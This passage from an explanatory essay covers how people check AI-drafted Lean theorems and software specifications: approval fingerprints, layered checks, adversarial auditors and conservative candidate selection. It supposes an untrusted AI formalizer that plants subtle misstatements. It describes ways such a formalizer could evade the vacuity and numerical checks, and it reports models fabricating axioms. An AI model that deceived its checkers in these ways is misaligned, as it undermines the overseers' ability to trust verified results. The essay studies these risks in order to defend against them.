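A person can write the formal statement without the AI if it is short and Mathlib already defines its terms. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so its formal version fits on one line. For most research theorems, it is more practical for the AI to draft the statement and a person to approve it.

*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system in which a person approves the main theorems and all the definitions that affect their meaning. Trellis includes this step because, in early experiments with simpler systems, even strong AI agents often wrote an unfaithful definition that changed the meaning of every theorem they were supposed to formalize.

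In one of the papers it formalized, by Domagoj Bradač, the main theorem gives a lower bound on the Ramsey number r(s, k). This is the smallest n such that any group of n people includes s who all know each other or k who are all strangers to each other. The theorem's Lean version uses a definition called RamseyNumber, which uses another called RamseyProperty.

Suppose the formalizer wrote s + 1 in place of s inside RamseyProperty. The text of the theorem would stay the same, so a person who read only the theorem would not see the change. But the theorem would now be about r(s + 1, k), which is at least as large as r(s, k), and a lower bound on a larger number is easier to prove.

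To prevent this, a program collects every definition that the theorem's statement uses, then every definition that those use, and stops when it reaches Mathlib. It ignores proofs, because a proof can't change what a theorem means. The person approves this collection, and the program stores a *fingerprint* of it, a short code computed from the content. If a later edit changes the fingerprint, Trellis requests approval again and won't mark the project complete without it. For example, changing a definition from D := 3 to D := 4 would require new approval for every main theorem that depends on D.

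This leaves much less to read. The finished formalization of Bradač's paper has 12,854 lines of Lean, but the meaning of its five main theorems depends only on their statements and four definitions. The run took about two days and used GPT-5.5 in every AI role.

Pegden concludes that the faithfulness of the main theorems doesn't depend on the reliability of any AI agent, which is right if the person reads the nine items correctly. Trellis also rejects unapproved axioms, so it would block the ones that GPT-5 fabricated in the two-stage experiment by Kim and colleagues. But DeepSeek-R1 still made errors in the translation when that experiment separated translation from proof, and in Trellis the person would have to catch those.

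The guarantee also doesn't cover the steps of the proof. AI reviewers check whether each lemma matches the paper, but the person approves only the main theorems and their definitions. A Trellis formalization could therefore differ from the written proof the way OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code did.

### What an approver can still miss

When a theorem needs new definitions, the approver can't rely on Mathlib's reviewers and has to judge the definitions directly. Known values can help. For example, r(3, 3) = 6, so the checker can use a trusted prover to confirm that RamseyNumber gives 6 for s = k = 3. With the planted s + 1, RamseyNumber would give r(4, 3), which is 9. A concept that nobody has used before may have no known values, in which case the approver can only test properties that the concept should have.

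Long requirements cause a different problem, because an approver can compare each clause of a specification with the English and still not notice that one is missing. *SWE-Proof* is a benchmark that attaches formal specifications to 500 real software issues, such as bug reports. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for these issues, omissions were the most common fault. Three AI auditors judged each specification and found that, averaged over three verification languages, 42.5% left out part of the required behaviour. Only 3.9% would accept a wrong program for the functions they did cover.

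A correct specification helps if someone can supply it. Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and about 95% with the benchmark's. Part of the gain came from learning where the fix belonged, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

When a requirement is too complex for a person to write, approval therefore works best in parts. The approver can list the required behaviours in English and then ask which clause covers each one. This makes omissions easier to see, but the list can be incomplete.

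### Several checks in a row

An approver who might misread a statement can run several kinds of check and accept the statement only if none of them objects. *Beyond LLM Judge* tests such a combination, built for a Lean version of a large reference work on mathematical functions. It has four layers:

- An AI model reads the Lean statement and compares it directly with the original.
- Two other models carry out a back-translation, with the comments removed from the Lean code.
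- Software calculates both sides of a formula at sample points and compares the results.
- Another program looks for signs that the statement is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true for a trivial reason.

For the last check, the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. This check exposed contradictory hypotheses in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The reference work lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts were increasing, which is impossible.

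The table compares the full combination with a single direct reading by GPT-5.5. The acceptance rates for wrong statements are calculated from the published counts.

| Test set | Check | Wrong statements accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | All layers | 5 of 289 (1.7%) | 45.1% |
| Reference work | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 289 (9.7%) | 17.6% |
| University textbooks | All layers | 3 of 106 (2.8%) | 38.4% |
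| University textbooks | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 106 (9.4%) | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | All layers | 14 of 204 (6.9%) | 14.7% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 8.0% |

The layers let through far fewer wrong statements, but they also rejected many more correct ones. The first test set favours them, because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of its wrong statements. Some of the rejections were justified, though. An expert reviewed the textbook statements that the layers had rejected despite a "correct" label and found defects in 61 of about 95. In 43 of those, the fault was in the English.

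According to one textbook exercise, a single constant C satisfies an inequality for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. For the function eᶻ and m = 1, the inequality becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², so C must be at least 1/|z|, which grows without bound as z approaches 0. No constant C can therefore work. The Lean version faithfully translated this false claim, and only the numerical check flagged the error.

The numerical check is useful to a weak checker because its warnings are usually right and come with specific numbers. In the audit of the three external collections, it gave 173 warnings, and only four were clear false alarms. But it can't test definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it was the most expensive layer, at about 20 cents per statement.

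### Why the miss rates can't simply be multiplied

If one layer misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%, it is tempting to conclude that the two together miss 2%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

This equals the simple product only if the second layer does as well on the errors the first one missed as it does on errors in general. If the second layer also misses all of those errors, the two together miss 10%.

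*Beyond LLM Judge* includes 160 statements that the researchers deliberately made wrong. Back-translation missed eight of them (5%) and the numerical check missed 49 (31%). If those failures were independent, about 2.5 statements would get past both checks. The full combination missed three, so multiplying the two rates gives a good estimate for the test set as a whole.

However, two of the three misses came from one group of 20 statements. These exploited the values that Lean assigns where a function is normally undefined, such as the result of dividing by zero. Back-translation missed two statements in this group, and the numerical check missed the same two. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, but there is also a plausible explanation. Such an error may appear only at isolated points, which random sampling will almost never pick and a reader can easily overlook.

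A strategic formalizer could submit only errors like those two, which got past every layer, whatever the average miss rate.

A formalizer that knows how a layer works can also defeat it more easily. The vacuity check relies on a proof from contradictory hypotheses still working when the program replaces the conclusion with a placeholder. A formalizer can write a proof that restates the original conclusion before deriving it from the contradiction. That proof will fail with the placeholder, so the check will miss the contradiction. It is safer to have a trusted prover look for a contradiction in the hypotheses, or to require an example that satisfies them all.

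The numerical check has a similar weakness if the formalizer writes the definitions. To calculate a special function, the software follows a link from the Lean definition to a version in a standard numerical library. If the Lean definition is wrong but the link points to the right function, the software tests the library's version and the statement passes. A trusted person therefore has to approve the definitions and the links.

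### Auditors who try to break the specification

In another arrangement, an AI auditor looks for faults, and a fault counts only when a program can confirm it. *SWE-Proof* used four auditors for each specification in the benchmark, and none of them saw the official fix for the issue.

One auditor tried to show that the verified program didn't correspond to the real code. Another looked for a wrong program that met the specification, and a third looked for conflicts between the specification and the issue. The fourth tried to work out the official fix from the specification, since a benchmark's specification shouldn't give away the answer. Across the 500 issues and a second set of 266 larger ones, the auditors produced 12,000 reports on about 3,000 specifications.

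To count as a finding, an auditor's claim that a specification is weak must come with something concrete, such as a wrong program, which the researchers then test by running the verifier or the real code. For the planted sorting specification, an auditor could submit the duplicate-removing program, which the verifier would accept.

An auditor that gives evidence for each fault it reports suits a weak checker well, because confirming a fault is much easier than finding one. People can check the evidence themselves, so they need to trust the auditor only when it reports no faults. In that case, it may help if the auditor comes from a different model family than the formalizer.

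How people fix a flaw that a checker finds also matters. A formalizer shown the duplicate-removing program could add a precondition that the input has no repeated values. This would eliminate the counterexample, but the specification would still be useless for lists like [2, 2, 1]. *SWE-Proof* avoided such patches by returning a specification to the first stage of construction when it admitted a wrong program.

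### Do few findings mean good specifications?

Every specification released with the benchmark has a clean report from its auditors because release required one, so these reports don't show how many faults the auditors missed.

Even without that selection, a low rate of findings would be ambiguous, because

share of specifications with a finding = share that are faulty × share of faulty ones that the auditors catch.

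If auditors find faults in 2% of specifications, it may be that 2% are faulty and the auditors catch them all, or that 20% are faulty and they catch a tenth. The 3.9% of Opus 4.8's specifications found to allow a wrong program is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The researchers also made small changes to correct programs and tested whether they still met the specifications. Of 25,457 altered programs, the verifier rejected 25,163 (about 99%) and accepted 211. The counts don't account for the other 83, on which the verifier may have reached no verdict. Some of the accepted programs were harmless because the change affected something deliberately left open in the specification. These results are good evidence that the specifications catch small programming errors, but they don't measure how well the auditors find wrong programs designed to pass.

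To measure the auditors, researchers can weaken specifications that they know are correct and count how often the auditors notice. For sorting, they could replace the condition on repeated values with the set condition. This calibration covers only the kinds of fault they plant, so they should include some that these auditors would find hard to catch. *SWE-Proof* says that the panel judging the model-written specifications was calibrated, but it treats the panel's verdicts as evidence, not proof.

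Other results suggest that the auditors do find real problems. Opus 4.8 resolved 425 of the 500 issues according to the hidden tests. For 134 of those 425, an auditor then found an input on which the model's code failed and the official fix gave the expected result. These findings depended on having a correct program for comparison, which people usually lack when they ask an AI to write a new program.

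The auditors couldn't see the code or the test results, but their verdicts on specifications also correlated with whether the issues were resolved. They rejected 92.3% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote for issues it failed to resolve, and 50.5% of those for issues it resolved. Rejecting specifications at random wouldn't produce this difference, though it may arise partly because harder issues make both the code and the specification worse.

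Without a calibration, comparing the findings of two auditors who work separately gives a rough estimate of what they missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 faults appear in both lists. The second auditor found two thirds of the first one's faults. If it also found two thirds of all faults, its 10 imply a total of 15, of which the two auditors together found 14. However, auditors with shared blind spots will overlap more on the faults they can see, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any fault planted so that neither auditor can see it.

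### Choosing the stronger specification

A checker who can't tell which of two specifications is right can choose the one that is less dangerous if wrong. For a condition that a program must meet, this is usually the stronger one, since rejecting a correct program is safer than certifying a wrong one.

The method of Acar and Goldweber, which searches from strong candidates to weak ones, follows this principle. Before the search moves from a stronger candidate u to a weaker one v, a solver isolates the extra cases that v would allow, which are those that satisfy

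v and not u.

If u is safe and all of these cases meet the English requirement, v is safe too. If the model's judgment of the cases is uncertain, the search stays at u.

For sorting, the planted specification v accepts some outputs that the faithful specification u rejects. These are sorted lists with the right set of values but the wrong number of repetitions, such as [1, 2] for the input [2, 2, 1]. The solver isolates this subtle difference, so the model no longer has to find it by comparing two formulas.

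If the model wrongly rejects a weakening during this search, the result is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only wrongly accepting a weakening can make it unsafe. In their study of 20 cloud-configuration rules, Acar and Goldweber checked 30 weakenings and strengthenings that the model had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one and couldn't decide seven. The refuted step didn't affect any of the selected formulas, and only two of the 20 were stricter than the expert's version.

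The guarantee also requires the starting candidate to be safe, which their program assumed without checking. In the larger study of 152 statements, ten sets of candidates contained no formula strong enough for the requirement, so the formula the search returned from each was too weak. Acar and Goldweber count these ten cases as abstentions because the search as designed would report that it had found no suitable formula. On that count, at least 149 of the 152 results were safe, as far as their audit could tell. If we count what the program actually returned, at most 139 (91.4%) were safe, because three other formulas were also too weak.

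The remedy is to have the model check the first candidate as well. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is then safe for any candidates, as long as the model never accepts a bad step. People can therefore let an untrusted formalizer propose the candidates.

But a formalizer that can propose unlimited candidates gets many chances to find a bad step that the model accepts, just as it does when it can submit many misstatements. People can limit the number of candidates or have a trusted model write most of them.

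Strengthening a postcondition makes a specification's guarantee stronger, but strengthening a precondition makes it weaker, because the program has to handle fewer inputs. For example, adding the precondition that a list has no repeated values weakens the guarantee. Adding a hypothesis to a theorem weakens it in the same way. To judge which specification is stronger, the solver should therefore compare whole guarantees, including the inputs they cover.

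### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What people must trust | Main cost | What a formalizer that knows the procedure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved statement | The approver's reading of the statement and its definitions | The approver's time | Draft a misleading statement, but not change it after approval |
| Layered checks | That no useful error passes every layer | 15% to 45% of correct statements rejected in tests | Look for an error that every layer misses |
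| Adversarial auditors | The auditors when they find nothing | Much more computing time | Look for a fault outside the auditors' abilities |
| Conservative selection | The model's verdict on the first candidate and on each weakening | Some results stricter than necessary | Offer many weakenings that look harmless |

The approved statement is the only arrangement whose benefit doesn't depend on predicting an AI's verdict. Once the person has approved it, the formalizer can't swap in a weaker theorem, even if it knows every detail of the fingerprint program. The other arrangements are most useful before approval, when they can help the person judge the draft.

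Approval also makes the other arrangements more practical. In the Bradač formalization, a checker who ran the layered checks on all 156 parts could expect about 70 false alarms at the 45.1% rate measured on the reference work. On the nine parts that the person has to approve, the same rate would give about four. The rate may differ for definitions, but a person could investigate four alarms carefully, and could also have several auditors attack each of the nine parts.
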